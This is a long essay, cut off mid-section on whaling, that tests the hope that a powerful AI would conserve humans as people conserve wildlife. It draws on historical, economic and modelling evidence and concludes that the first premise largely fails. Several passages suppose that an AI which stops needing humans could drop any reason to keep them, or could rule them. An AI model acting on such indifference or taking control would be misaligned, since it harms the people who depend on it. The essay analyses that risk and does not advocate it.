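# Does growing power make agents protect the weaker parties around them?

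## The claim that powerful AI would conserve humans

Several engineers, scientists and business leaders have voiced some form of the hope that machines far more capable than people might choose to look after people, much as people now look after wild animals, forests and reefs. This hope rests on an analogy with the history of conservation. As the story usually goes, humans hunted wild animals and cleared wild land while they were poor and in danger from nature. Once they became powerful and fairly secure, they began to set land aside, ban the hunting of rare species and spend money on keeping those species alive. By this analogy, an artificial intelligence (AI) that became powerful and secure enough would also start to conserve what was around it, including humans.

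In its strongest form, this hope depends only on the AI being an agent (anything that acts in pursuit of goals) whose concern widens when it has little left to fear and plenty to spare. The AI need not be obedient or grateful, or want anything that people can supply, and nobody has to have worked out how to build human values into it. Preserving humans would take few of such an agent's resources, and it could not easily bring them back once they were gone. Humans provide a partial precedent, since they protect gorillas without a stronger species forcing them to.

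### Butler's machines, which needed people

The oldest statement resembling this hope rests on machines' dependence on people rather than on their power. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that machines were improving so much faster than animals and plants that they would in time become the superior race, and man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler expected domestication to suit us. He thought that people on the whole treat their livestock kindly, and that machines would treat people kindly because they could not exist without people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. But he thought machines would depend on people entirely only until they could reproduce by themselves, a day he considered very remote.

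Butler did not welcome the prospect. He closed the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. He used the passage again in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, but there he attributed the argument that machines would be kind to people who were too ready to accept machine rule, and he introduced it with the words "Herein lies our danger".

Butler's reason is dependence, meaning how much the stronger agent needs what the weaker party supplies. A weaker party is a being or group that cannot stop the stronger agent from harming or displacing it. The two have an exchange partnership when each needs the other and both gain. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) counts the economics writer Noah Smith and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman among those who expect people to stay needed in a similar way, and asks how long the arrangement could last.

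Mohseni's model has humans and an AI dividing one unit of resources. The AI works at full productivity only if humans get at least a share x̄, enough to keep up the labour and infrastructure it relies on. Below that share its productivity falls to a fraction θ, so θ measures how independent of humans it is. Humans, for their part, need a share x_h to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI cares nothing for people, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only when

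θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

If the larger of the two shares is a fifth, the partnership can benefit both sides only while an AI without human help is less than four-fifths as productive as one with it. Past that point, the AI does better by keeping everything.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether natural selection among AI systems would bear out Butler's sentence. In their model, copies of an AI system share the same trained network and computers, so they can all fail together. If people try harder to restore systems that have helped them, helping people acts as insurance against such a failure. This insurance loses its value when people cannot tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones. It also loses its value once the systems can restore themselves, so the kindness Butler described would last about as long as the systems needed people.

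The conservation hope is meant to apply once the AI no longer needs humans. Mohseni places it closest to the view of the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who think the outcome depends on what the AI cares about. The model represents this with α, the weight between 0 and 1 that the AI gives to human well-being relative to its own goal. Hinton and Russell are concerned with what kind of AI people should build. Someone who relies on the analogy with conservation makes the bolder claim that α would rise by itself as the AI gained power and lost its fears.

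### Reserves, gardens and pets

The plainest early statement of that claim comes from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. He had been afraid that computers would replace people, and at a technology conference in Austin in June 2015 he explained why he had stopped worrying. Snyder (2015), in *Apple’s co-founder*, reports his prediction that machines would one day be clever enough to see that they must preserve nature, which to him included people, since "humans are part of nature". He imagined that in some hundreds of years people would live like well-kept dogs. He gave two other reasons at the same event. He said robots would help us because we were the "gods originally", which sounds more like gratitude than conservation. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* also reports his prediction that machines will "realise they need us", which is Butler's argument. Wozniak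 did not separate the three reasons, but the last would no longer apply if machines stopped needing people, while the other two could still apply.

James Lovelock also had mixed reasons for expecting powerful AI to keep humans. He was the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings together regulate conditions on Earth. Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020) is an extract from *Novacene*, his 2019 book about the age he expected to follow the human one. His "cyborgs" are electronic beings that descend from today's AI, design themselves, and think so fast that people seem to them as plants seem to us. He wrote that cyborg scientists "may well exhibit collections of live humans", much as Londoners go to Kew Gardens to look at the plants. He meant the comparison kindly. In an interview, Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, he said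 of plants, "We like them", and he saw no reason why cyborgs should not have a similar range of relationships with the beings that came before them.

However, most of the reassurance in the extract comes from another form of dependence, this time for climate rather than repairs. The cyborgs will, "initially at least", need the whole organic world to keep the planet cool, so they and we will have no cause for war. Only the remark about Kew gives people a place in the cyborgs' world for any other reason.

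Elon Musk has used the comparison with animals both to warn and to reassure. In 2015, according to Snyder, he warned that a superintelligence would treat people like "pet Labradors". In another interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he pointed to the gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees that humans had pushed into small habitats, and suggested that the same could happen to people. By July 2023 he had a hopeful version, arguing that the safest AI would be a maximally curious one because, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

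The chimpanzee comparison came up again in February 2026, when Musk talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about the mission of his AI company xAI, which is to understand the universe. Patel remarked that humans also try to understand the universe but are not expanding the range of chimpanzees. Musk replied that humans could exterminate all chimpanzees but had instead made protected zones for them. He hoped AI would do more than that for humans. He said an AI with the right values would want human civilisation to expand, and that by wiping people out it would gain a tiny number of extra robots but lose everything it might have learned from watching what became of them. He did not think people would stay in control of anything vastly more intelligent than they are, and he called all of this a matter of probabilities. Patel was not persuaded that humans are the most interesting thing an AI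 could make out of the same atoms.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of modern neural networks, predicted that AIs would leave humans alone rather than conserve them. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he said that AIs will be fascinated by people until they understand life and civilisation. After that they will be more interested in one another and will move out into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth. He expected people to survive as frogs do, since humans don't want to exterminate frogs just because they are smarter than them, but he granted that humans have wiped out many species by accident.

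The idea that AI might keep humans as pets is older than any of these remarks, and it has not always been a cheerful one. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". *This week in The History of AI*, a series of short historical notes, treats the line as a warning.

The people who have spelled out the analogy with conservation most carefully reject it. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* is a page on If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They say they have heard the hope that AIs would keep humans around much as humans try to preserve nature. They answer that an AI's desires would probably be too strange for that, and that humans conserve nature selectively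 anyway.

### Power, security, value and preservation

Those remarks use a few ideas loosely that the argument needs kept apart.

Power is an agent's ability to get what it wants from its surroundings, whether or not others agree. Security is how little the agent has to fear for its survival and basic needs. The owner of a large company who may lose it to a rival next month has power but little security, while a retired clerk with a paid-off house and a dependable pension has security but little power. The analogy with conservation needs both, because humans are supposed to have become gentler towards wolves and forests once they could do as they liked with them and no longer had reason to be afraid. An AI might well have power without security, since it could be immensely capable and still face a real prospect that people or a rival AI will shut it down.

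A thing has instrumental value when it is worth having as a means to something else, and intrinsic value when it is worth having for its own sake. A man who keeps an old tree only because it shades his kitchen will fell it once he has bought an awning. His neighbour, who keeps a similar tree because she thinks the tree itself matters, would keep it even if she had an awning. Butler's machines value people instrumentally, as the man values his tree. Musk's curious AI is harder to classify because he talks about it in both ways. If it wants people around for what it can learn from them, their value to it is instrumental and lasts until it has learned enough. If it simply finds a world with people in it better than a world without them, their value is intrinsic.

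Preservation means keeping a kind of thing in existence. Welfare is how well its members live, and self-rule is how far they decide for themselves. A farm park that keeps a small flock of a rare breed of sheep preserves the breed even if half the sheep are lame. A good vet would improve their welfare, but the sheep still wouldn't choose their pasture or their mates. The futures that people have sketched for humanity differ in these three respects. Lovelock's exhibition would preserve humans but leaves their welfare and self-rule open. Wozniak's family pets have excellent welfare and no self-rule, and Musk would like a growing civilisation that is not in charge.

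### The argument in five premises

People usually express hopes of this kind in a single sentence and leave out most of the reasoning, as is common in talk about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 1,943 conclusions they found, 76 per cent rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left about a third of their causal claims and over two-fifths of their value judgements unstated.

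Written out in full, the case for expecting a powerful AI to conserve humans runs like this:

1. As humans gained power and security, they came to protect wild nature.
2. Their power and security caused the change.
3. Humans would stand to AI as protected nature stands to humans, and not as livestock or pests do.
4. Such protection would be good for those who received it.
5. The same causes would act on an AI.

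So a sufficiently powerful and secure AI would come to protect humans, and humans would be well off under its protection.

Wozniak's sentence about keeping nature depends on all of these premises but states none of them outright. The first can be checked against the historical record of who protected what, when, and how much wild nature was left by then. The causal claim needs more evidence, since two things can rise together without either causing the other. If people began to protect wolves because wolves had become rare, or because farmers no longer needed the land, then power and security were at most part of the reason.

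The claim compares humans to protected nature because people treat different animals differently. The same country may protect eagles in a reserve, keep chickens in sheds and poison rats, though it has about the same power over all three. Anyone who expects an AI to conserve humans must expect it to treat them like the eagles. Butler, by contrast, was content for humans to be treated like horses and dogs, and thought they would benefit.

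Whether protection is good for the protected is partly a question of fact and partly one of value. Researchers can study how animals live in reserves and zoos, and how peoples have fared under stronger states that undertook to protect them. But Wozniak and his listeners could reasonably differ over how much a safe and comfortable life is worth to people who no longer govern themselves. Koçak and her colleagues found that opposing speakers on the existential risk from AI, the risk that it destroys humanity, divide mainly over causes and forecasts, so values may not account for most of the disagreement. Even so, the conclusion that humans would be well off requires a value judgment.

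The forecast that powerful AI would conserve humans depends on extending claims about humans to AI. Those claims could be true because of something peculiar to humans, such as their evolution as social animals that raise helpless young. An AI with a different origin might respond to safety and plenty differently, or not at all, so someone could accept the claims about humans without extending them to AI. Someone could also accept that an AI would preserve humans but deny that they would be well off, in which case the conclusion is only that the species would survive.

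A case would support the argument if an agent first gained power or security, then increased its protection of a weaker party it did not need, and maintained that protection even when it required large sacrifices. A case would count against the argument if an agent gained power but the weaker party fared the same or worse, or if the protection came from something an AI might lack.

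## Four ways that power can change how the weak are treated

The second premise of the argument is that power and security caused people to protect wild nature. Power and security could have had this effect in at least four ways. The stronger agent may always have wanted to be kind and now have the resources to do it. The weaker party may stop being a threat. The stronger agent may stop needing what the weaker party supplies. Or the stronger agent's values may change, so that it cares more about the weaker party. All four can produce the same behaviour for a while, but they lead to different forecasts about what happens next.

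### The farmer and the wolf

Suppose a farmer keeps a few cattle below a wood where wolves live. While she is poor, she shoots every wolf she sees. Thirty years later she is rich, and a pack lives in the wood undisturbed.

Her early hostility is easy to understand. Braczkowski, O'Bryan and colleagues (2023), in *The unequal burden of human-wildlife conflict*, estimated what losing one 250-kilogram calf would cost a cattle keeper on an average income in 133 countries with large carnivores. The calf was worth 4 per cent of a year's income in developed countries, 32 per cent in developing countries, and more than a whole year's income in eight countries, including Mozambique and Laos. Those are potential losses from a model, but real losses also occur. In a valley in northern Pakistan, 100 households lost 310 animals to predators between 2014 and 2019, 168 of them to wolves, and *Patterns of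 livestock depredation and Human–wildlife conflict in Misgar valley* lists retaliatory killing among the main threats to the carnivores there.

The farmer may leave the wolves alone now because she can afford to. Braczkowski and colleagues found that cattle prices were similar in rich and poor countries, so a calf is a smaller share of a rich farmer's income mainly because her income is larger. If she always liked wolves a little, a calf was once far more than she would give up for them, but now she hardly notices losing one. This explanation requires that she liked wolves to begin with, because otherwise getting richer would not make her willing to pay to have them around.

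Or perhaps the wolves no longer threaten her, because she has put up an electric fence and drives where she used to walk. This removes her reason to shoot them without giving her a reason to protect them, and she might sell the wood for timber without considering the pack. Being dangerous can even help a weaker party. Mohseni distinguishes two kinds of leverage that it may have over a stronger one: being needed and being able to harm it. Wolves can't use the threat of attack to bargain, but a weak neighbour who can do some damage may win concessions, and may lose them once the stronger side has nothing to fear.

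The farmer may also have stopped needing the wolves. She used to sell their pelts in lean winters, and in summer the pack kept deer out of her oats. Now she has no reason to trap wolves or to want them nearby, so whether they gain depends on which motive was stronger. Tractors similarly freed working horses from pulling ploughs but gave farmers much less reason to breed them.

Writers on AI tend to stress one half of this mechanism. Mohseni points out that exchange partnerships between species often break down when one partner stops needing the other. He cites Barnett for the opposite view, that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Both could be true, but neither gives the AI a reason to look after anyone.

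Finally, the farmer may have come to care more about wolves. She would then give up more for them than she would have before at the same income. Money might have caused this by giving her the leisure to watch them, but so might having a daughter who studied biology. Wealth could also have made her care less, and she might still protect the wolves more than before if the cost to her had fallen far enough.

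These explanations give different predictions once her circumstances change again. Each row below supposes that only one of them is true.

| Why she leaves the wolves alone | If she loses most of her money | If wolves get through the fence | If a developer offers a high price for the wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can afford to | She gives up less for them and may start shooting again | She accepts losses up to what she is willing to pay | She sells if the price is more than the wolves are worth to her |
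| They no longer threaten her | Nothing changes while the fence holds | She shoots them | She sells |
| She no longer needs anything from them | She may trap them for pelts again | She has no reason to accept the losses | She sells |
| She cares about them more | She gives up less than when she was rich, but more than when she was first poor | She accepts bigger losses than she once would have at this income | She refuses some offers that she once would have accepted at this income |

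Someone who expects an AI to care more about humans as it gains power is predicting the effect in the last row. A more modest forecast relies only on the first row. It assumes that the AI already cares slightly about humans and that keeping them will continue to take few of its resources.

### How willingness to pay grows with income

Economists have studied affordability more closely than the other mechanisms. They work with willingness to pay, the most that a person would give up to get or keep something. For nature they often measure it by contingent valuation, which means asking people in a survey what they would pay, perhaps through a tax, to save a wetland or a species. A simple formula relates the answer to income:

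W = kY^e

Willingness to pay is W = kY^e, where Y is a person's income, k is how much she cares, and e is the income elasticity of willingness to pay. When her income rises by 1 per cent, W rises by about e per cent. The share of her income that she would give is W/Y = kY^(e−1). If e is between 0 and 1, she will offer more money as she grows richer, but a smaller share of her income. If e is above 1, the share rises too.

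Jacobsen and Hanley (2008), in *Are there income effects on global willingness to pay for biodiversity conservation?*, collected 145 estimates from 46 surveys on six continents. They chose surveys in which people valued habitats and species largely for their existence rather than their use. They estimated e at 0.38, whether they used respondents' reported income or national income per head. The result is not very firm, because income was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for all the other differences between the surveys.

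*Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) gives the main current estimate. It uses a much larger sample of 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay, from 396 studies in 74 countries. The studies covered ecosystem services, which are benefits that people get from nature, such as flood control, clean air and places to walk. The central estimate of e is 0.59, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.72. The table shows what some of these estimates would imply if a person's income rose tenfold.

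| Estimate | e | Willingness to pay grows to | Share of income, relative to the old share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobsen and Hanley, biodiversity | 0.38 | 2.4 times | 24% |
| Drupp and colleagues, all services | 0.59 | 3.9 times | 39% |
| Drupp and colleagues, forests | 0.66 | 4.6 times | 46% |
| Drupp and colleagues, biodiversity | 0.77 | 5.9 times | 59% |
| Drupp and colleagues, studies in Asia | 0.28 | 1.9 times | 19% |
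| Drupp and colleagues, studies in Europe | 0.82 | 6.6 times | 66% |

Differences in method probably explain some of the spread. Jacobsen and Hanley got 0.38 from a model with income as the only explanatory variable, and when Drupp and colleagues removed nearly all their controls, their estimate for all services also fell to 0.38. Time seems to matter less, as Drupp and colleagues found 0.65 for surveys up to 2010 and 0.55 for later ones.

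One of their results is weak evidence for the opposite view, that we can expect kindness from the very powerful. Among the quarter of observations with the highest incomes, e was 1.91, which would mean that the richest people offer a growing share of their income as they get richer. But this estimate rests on 183 observations and has a standard error of 0.54, so the true value could be slightly below 1. When the researchers split the sample in half instead, e was 0.71 for the richer half and 0.68 for the poorer half.

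Even if e is below 1, the old view that environmental quality is a luxury good could still be right. A luxury good is one that people buy disproportionately more of as they get richer, so, as Jacobsen and Hanley explain, the label depends on how much people would choose to buy. But no individual can choose how many elephants Sri Lanka has, so a survey can only measure what each person would pay for a number that is the same for everyone.

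The surveys also have weaknesses. People don't usually have to hand over the money they say they would pay. Drupp and colleagues mention an argument by Schläpfer that respondents anchor on the sums suggested to them, which would make income appear to matter less than it does. The studies also mostly compare different people rather than following the same people as they grow richer. If people in rich countries happen to care more about nature, k is higher there, and the estimate of e partly reflects that difference in values as well as what people can afford.

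### What it costs to leave a forest standing

Whether people protect a forest depends on how much they are willing to give up for it, compared with how much they would have to give up by leaving the land, matter or energy to the weaker party.

Suppose a household earns 10,000 a year and would pay 100 a year to keep a nearby forest. Clearing it for crops would bring in 200 a year, so the household clears it. If income rises tenfold and e is 0.7, willingness to pay rises about fivefold (10^0.7 is roughly 5), to 500. The household then keeps the forest if the crops would still bring in only 200, but clears it if their value has also risen tenfold, to 2,000. In the latter case, the case for keeping the forest is weaker than before, because willingness to pay has fallen from half of the opportunity cost to a quarter.

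More generally, if willingness to pay grows with income Y as Y^e and opportunity cost grows as Y^c, their ratio varies as Y^(e−c). As people get richer, protection becomes more likely if e is greater than c and less likely if e is smaller. Even when cost grows faster, protection can continue until the ratio falls to one. If e is 0.7 and c is 1, each tenfold rise in income halves the ratio, so people who valued a forest at eight times what it cost them to keep would break even only after their income had risen a thousandfold.

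Much of the land that governments protect is cheap to protect. Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, looked at protected areas in 147 countries and found that most national networks favour high, steep land far from roads and cities, which people were unlikely to clear anyway. This also makes parks look more effective than they are. When *Global protected area impacts* controlled for the kind of land that parks stand on, the parks' estimated effect on land cover fell in about 80 per cent of countries. The pattern doesn't prove that officials care little about nature, since a government that cared deeply might still choose cheap land first to protect more of it with the same money. But it does make the area under protection a poor guide to how much people would sacrifice for nature.

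Opportunity costs vary widely by location. For tropical forests, *An assessment of monitoring requirements and costs* gives a range of 30,000 to 250,000 US dollars per square kilometre, with much lower costs where the alternative is subsistence rather than commercial farming. *Global economic trade-offs between wild nature and tropical agriculture* compares what farmers would earn from cleared forest with the carbon and other benefits lost. Clearing was generally a net loss in Latin America, where farm earnings were low. In much of Southeast Asia it was a net gain, though that result was sensitive to uncertainty in the estimates.

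Growing power can itself raise the cost of restraint, because a more capable agent could gain more from using what it leaves alone. Phelps, Carrasco and colleagues (2013), in *Agricultural intensification escalates future conservation costs*, modelled how more productive farming would affect conservation. They found that earnings from cleared land could rise so much that keeping forest would cost significantly more than carbon credits were likely to pay. National University of Singapore's *Agricultural Intensification Escalates Future Conservation Costs* (2019), a summary of the work, maps forests in the Democratic Republic of the Congo where intensive cassava and maize could have this effect. It also describes oil palm plantations spreading onto steep, previously unfarmable slopes, the sort of land that has often been cheapest to protect. Phelps and his colleagues called their model "illustrative,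 rather than predictive", according to Mongabay's *Conservation policies that boost farm yields may ultimately undermine forest protection* (2013), and it left out payments for water and biodiversity. Still, it gives a plausible case in which the progress that makes people rich also makes c high.

### Why behaviour alone cannot show that values changed

If people leave a forest standing, an observer can infer at most that they were willing to give up what they would have gained by clearing it. They may have come to care more about the forest, grown richer, or found that the land was worth less to them than before.

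A laboratory experiment shows how much behaviour can vary while values stay the same. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner, and varied what a token was worth to each. In one session, students with 40 tokens passed on an average of 3.4 when a token was worth four points to them and one to the partner. When a token was worth one point to them and four to the partner, they passed on 14.8. The same students gave their partners about 59 points instead of 3.4, roughly seventeen times as many, because each token they passed on now took less from them and gave the partner more.

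Andreoni and Miller also checked whether each student's choices were consistent with one fixed set of preferences. For all but three students they were, or very nearly. The test was demanding, since 78 per cent of people choosing at random in the standard set of eight choices would have failed it. But about 23 per cent of the students kept everything for themselves at every price. Lowering the price of giving did not help their partners, just as a rise in income has no effect in the formula when k is zero.

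Outside the laboratory, the effects of wealth are harder to separate from those of values. In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) deliberately delivered letters to the wrong addresses in a Dutch city, 180 to rich households and 180 to poor ones. Each letter contained a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either cash or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use. Rich households sent on 81 per cent of the letters and poor households 38 per cent. This made rich households 113 per cent more likely to send a letter on, but the difference fell to 48 per cent after the researchers allowed for the temptation of cash, the time since payday and the distance to a mailbox.

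The three economists changed their conclusions over time. In an earlier version, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, they found no difference in social preferences once they controlled for the pressures of poverty and the value of money to each household. They concluded that the rich simply had more money. In 2021 they reported that a sizeable gap remained and that they could not identify its cause from their data. It will be even harder to infer a nation's values from its national parks than a household's from a posted letter.

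Scarcity can also lead people to protect nature more without making them care more about it. In the model that Drupp and colleagues use, preferences stay fixed, but people are willing to pay more for each remaining unit of nature as incomes grow and nature shrinks. They estimate that ecosystem services declined by about 1 per cent a year between 1993 and 2016, while income per head grew by 1.8 per cent. For forests, their projections imply that willingness to pay per hectare would be 47 per cent higher in thirty years. A country whose preferences haven't changed might therefore start protecting its last forests after clearing the rest.

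Some economists would look for explanations of this kind before concluding that values had changed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that one should keep searching for differences in prices and incomes, and treat tastes as stable and similar between people. One of their examples is a man who listens to more good music the more he hears. They say his taste has not changed, but he has become better at appreciating music, so he gets more from each hour of listening. One could say the same of a farmer who learns to enjoy watching wolves. Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis could not be directly proved. It works best as a warning against inferring a change of values too quickly, since a determined person can redescribe almost any such change as a hidden change in prices.

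Larger sacrifices are better evidence of changed values. With ten times its old income and unchanged values, the illustrative household would pay about 500 for the forest. If it turned down 1,000 a year to keep the forest, then k must have at least doubled, assuming that e is 0.7. But if e were 1, the household would have been willing to pay 1,000 without caring more than before. The evidence would be stronger still if the household began to protect the forest while its income and costs stayed the same, or if it kept protecting the forest after becoming poor again, at a cost it would once have refused.

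## Human power and wild nature from the Ice Age to the present

The first premise, that humans came to protect wild nature as they gained power and security, is false for most of history. As people grew more powerful over tens of thousands of years, many of the largest animals on Earth disappeared. Apart from the hunting grounds of kings and nobles, protection on a national scale is only about 150 years old, and it began in countries that had already lost much of what they set out to protect.

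### The loss of the largest animals

Fifty thousand years ago mammoths lived in Europe, ground sloths as heavy as elephants lived in South America, and Australia had marsupials the size of rhinoceroses. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) counted 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. The losses came mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia and New Guinea, from about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, about 1,000 years ago on Madagascar and about 600 years ago in New Zealand.

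Human power was rising as people spread out of Africa with fire, good weapons and the ability to hunt in organised groups. They met animals that had never learned to avoid them. But the climate was changing too, and researchers still disagree about whether people or climate caused the Ice Age extinctions of large animals.

Svenning and colleagues blame people for the extinctions of large animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through many swings of climate at least as severe as the last one. Earlier cold periods had killed off trees and shellfish, but not large animals in particular. Bergman and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used the genomes of 139 surviving species of large mammal to estimate their past numbers, and found that 91 per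 cent had also declined. The timing matched the spread of humans better than it matched changes in climate.

The evidence from North America is less clear. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough guide to how many animals or people were alive then. They linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, used the same data but allowed for uncertainty in the dates. They found a relationship between animal numbers and climate, but none between animal and human numbers. Critics replied that no accurate guide to population exists for those millennia. Stewart and colleagues stood by their result in 2022.

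There is also little direct evidence of hunting. Archaeologists have found few kill sites, and one well-known piece of Australian evidence has recently been discounted. Researchers had taken a cut on the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo as a sign of butchery, but *Australia's First Peoples* reports that people probably made the cut when the bone was already a fossil.

Hunters could have wiped out a slow-breeding species without killing many animals. If a population can grow by at most 5 per cent a year and hunters take 6 per cent, it shrinks by about 1 per cent a year. Over thirty years numbers would fall by about a quarter, which a hunter could easily mistake for bad luck, but after 460 years only one animal in a hundred would remain. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, notes that the whole human population may have been half that of present-day London, and that people could have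 been decisive even if they only tipped a balance that climate had already disturbed.

Islands provide the strongest evidence that people caused the extinctions, because their large animals died out within the last few thousand years, when the climate was fairly stable. New Zealand lost its moa, giant flightless birds, soon after the first Polynesian settlers arrived. Holdaway and colleagues estimated in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014) that the settlers numbered no more than a couple of thousand at the time.

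The Ice Age counts against the idea that power alone makes people protective. It counts less against the full premise, which also requires security, because hunters who could overpower a mammoth could still be hungry by the end of the month.

### Sympathy for nature in England and America

England between 1500 and 1800 is a better test, because many of its people became safer as well as more powerful. Keith Thomas's history *Man and the Natural World* (1983) describes how their attitudes changed. At the start of the period, preachers commonly taught that God had made animals and plants for human use, and travellers thought mountains ugly. Tudor laws required parishes to pay bounties for the heads of foxes, polecats, kites and hedgehogs. By 1800, educated people kept pets, wrote against cruelty and travelled to the Lake District for the view.

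Thomas connected the change with the growth of towns. London grew from perhaps 50,000 people to nearly a million, and its residents began to miss the countryside. Many of them no longer worked with animals, which made it easier to think of animals as companions. Safety from wild beasts helped too, but it can't have been the immediate trigger, because the wolves had gone from England by about 1500, some two centuries before the new feelings became common. Thomas also gave weight to two influences that an agent could lack even if it became rich and safe. Naturalists had begun to study species for their own sake, and a religious tradition held people answerable to God for how they treated other creatures.

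Wild nature declined while sympathy for it grew. Landowners drained the fens and enclosed the commons. Woodland covered roughly 15 per cent of England in 1086 and only about 5 per cent by 1900, and the great bustard stopped breeding there in the 1830s. Parliament passed its first law to protect wild birds, the Sea Birds Preservation Act, in 1869. Thomas saw that the new feelings conflicted with the way English society fed and enriched itself, and he thought people had avoided facing this by compromising and keeping the unpleasant parts out of sight.

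The same feelings arose in the United States, where there was far more wild land. Roderick Nash, in *Wilderness and the American Mind* (1967), found that pioneers mostly hated wilderness, which they had to clear before they could farm. Its admirers were writers, artists and travellers from eastern cities. Nash thought scarcity was a major reason that large numbers of Americans began to value wild country around 1890, when the census showed that the frontier had closed.

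The United States gave up little to create its early national parks. Congress created Yellowstone in 1872 to keep its geysers and hot springs out of private hands, after supporters had assured it that the land was useless for farming. The park's managers soon excluded the Native peoples who had hunted there. Protection could give way when it meant giving up something valuable, as in 1913, when Congress let San Francisco dam the Hetch Hetchy valley, inside Yosemite National Park, for water and power.

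Forty years later a similar dispute ended differently. The government wanted to build a dam at Echo Park, inside Dinosaur National Monument, but Congress gave up the plan in 1956 after a national campaign. In 1964 it passed the Wilderness Act, which immediately protected about 9 million acres and now covers about 112 million, roughly 5 per cent of the country. Nash read the two disputes as evidence that American opinion had changed, and they are some of the best evidence available because the two proposals were so similar. But they don't settle the matter, because American income per head had roughly doubled between the two votes and the government had other places to build. It dammed Glen Canyon, which lay outside any park, under the same law that spared Echo Park.

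### The American bison

Andrew Isenberg estimates in *The Destruction of the Bison* (2000) that the Great Plains could support about 30 million bison. Their numbers were falling before 1870 because Plains peoples on horseback hunted for the robe trade as well as for food, settlers' livestock competed for grass, and droughts killed many calves. But 10 to 15 million were still alive then, and hunters killed nearly all of them in little more than ten years.

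The economist M. Scott Taylor explained the speed of the bison slaughter in *Buffalo Hunt* (2011). Around 1871 European tanners learned to turn bison hides into leather tough enough for factory belts. Anyone could shoot a bison, so no hunter gained by leaving one for next year. A falling price would normally have slowed the hunters, but the hides went to a world market large enough that the price didn't fall as more were sold. The new railways carried the hides east. The southern herd was almost gone by 1879 and the northern herd by 1883.

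The federal government could have tried to stop the killing of the bison but chose not to. Congress passed a bill to protect them in 1874, but President Grant let it die unsigned. His interior secretary, Columbus Delano, had written the year before that he would not much regret the animals' disappearance, because of its effect on the Plains peoples who lived by hunting them. The army was still fighting those peoples, so officials saw some strategic value in the loss. The state was becoming much more powerful, yet its officials welcomed the destruction of an animal it had the means to protect.

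In 1889 the zoologist William Hornaday published a count of the surviving American bison. He put the total at 1,091: 85 running free and unprotected in the United States, 200 in Yellowstone, about 550 in northern Canada, and 256 in captivity. Poachers reduced the Yellowstone herd to about two dozen by 1902, although Congress had made killing the park's bison a crime in 1894.

Most of today's plains bison descend from animals that a handful of people kept. Some of these people were ranchers who hoped to sell the bison or cross them with cattle. Samuel Walking Coyote, a Pend d'Oreille man, brought a few calves to the Flathead valley in Montana, and their descendants became one of the largest herds. Hornaday and others founded the American Bison Society in 1905, with Theodore Roosevelt as honorary president. The society raised money to stock new reserves, including one on land that the government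 took from the Flathead reservation.

Scarcity seems to have started the rescue of the bison, since very few people outside the Plains showed much interest until the animals were almost gone. Campaigning then mattered a great deal, because the remaining thousand needed protection from poachers. Cattle, as a substitute, both helped and hindered the rescue. They supplied beef and leather, so the country no longer needed bison, but they had also taken over the grassland, which made it expensive to give back.

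The United States has preserved the plains bison on land it could easily spare. About 20,000 now live in conservation herds, less than a tenth of one per cent of the former population. Some 400,000 more live in commercial herds, where most are eventually slaughtered for meat. Managers still kill or remove many of the bison that wander out of Yellowstone in winter, because ranchers fear they will infect cattle with brucellosis.

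### Whales

Bison hunting ended within a generation, but whaling lasted long enough for technology, prices and public opinion to change several times, which makes their separate effects easier to see.

The sociologist Richard York showed in *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales* (2017) that whalers killed far more whales after kerosene began replacing whale oil in lamps in the 1850s. This contradicts the usual story that petroleum saved the whales. Engines let whalers catch fast species that sailing ships could not, and the explosive harpoon killed whales that men in rowing boats would have left alone. From 1925, factory ships with stern ramps processed carcasses at sea, far from any port. Demand also recovered because chemists had learned to harden whale oil for use in margarine and soap.

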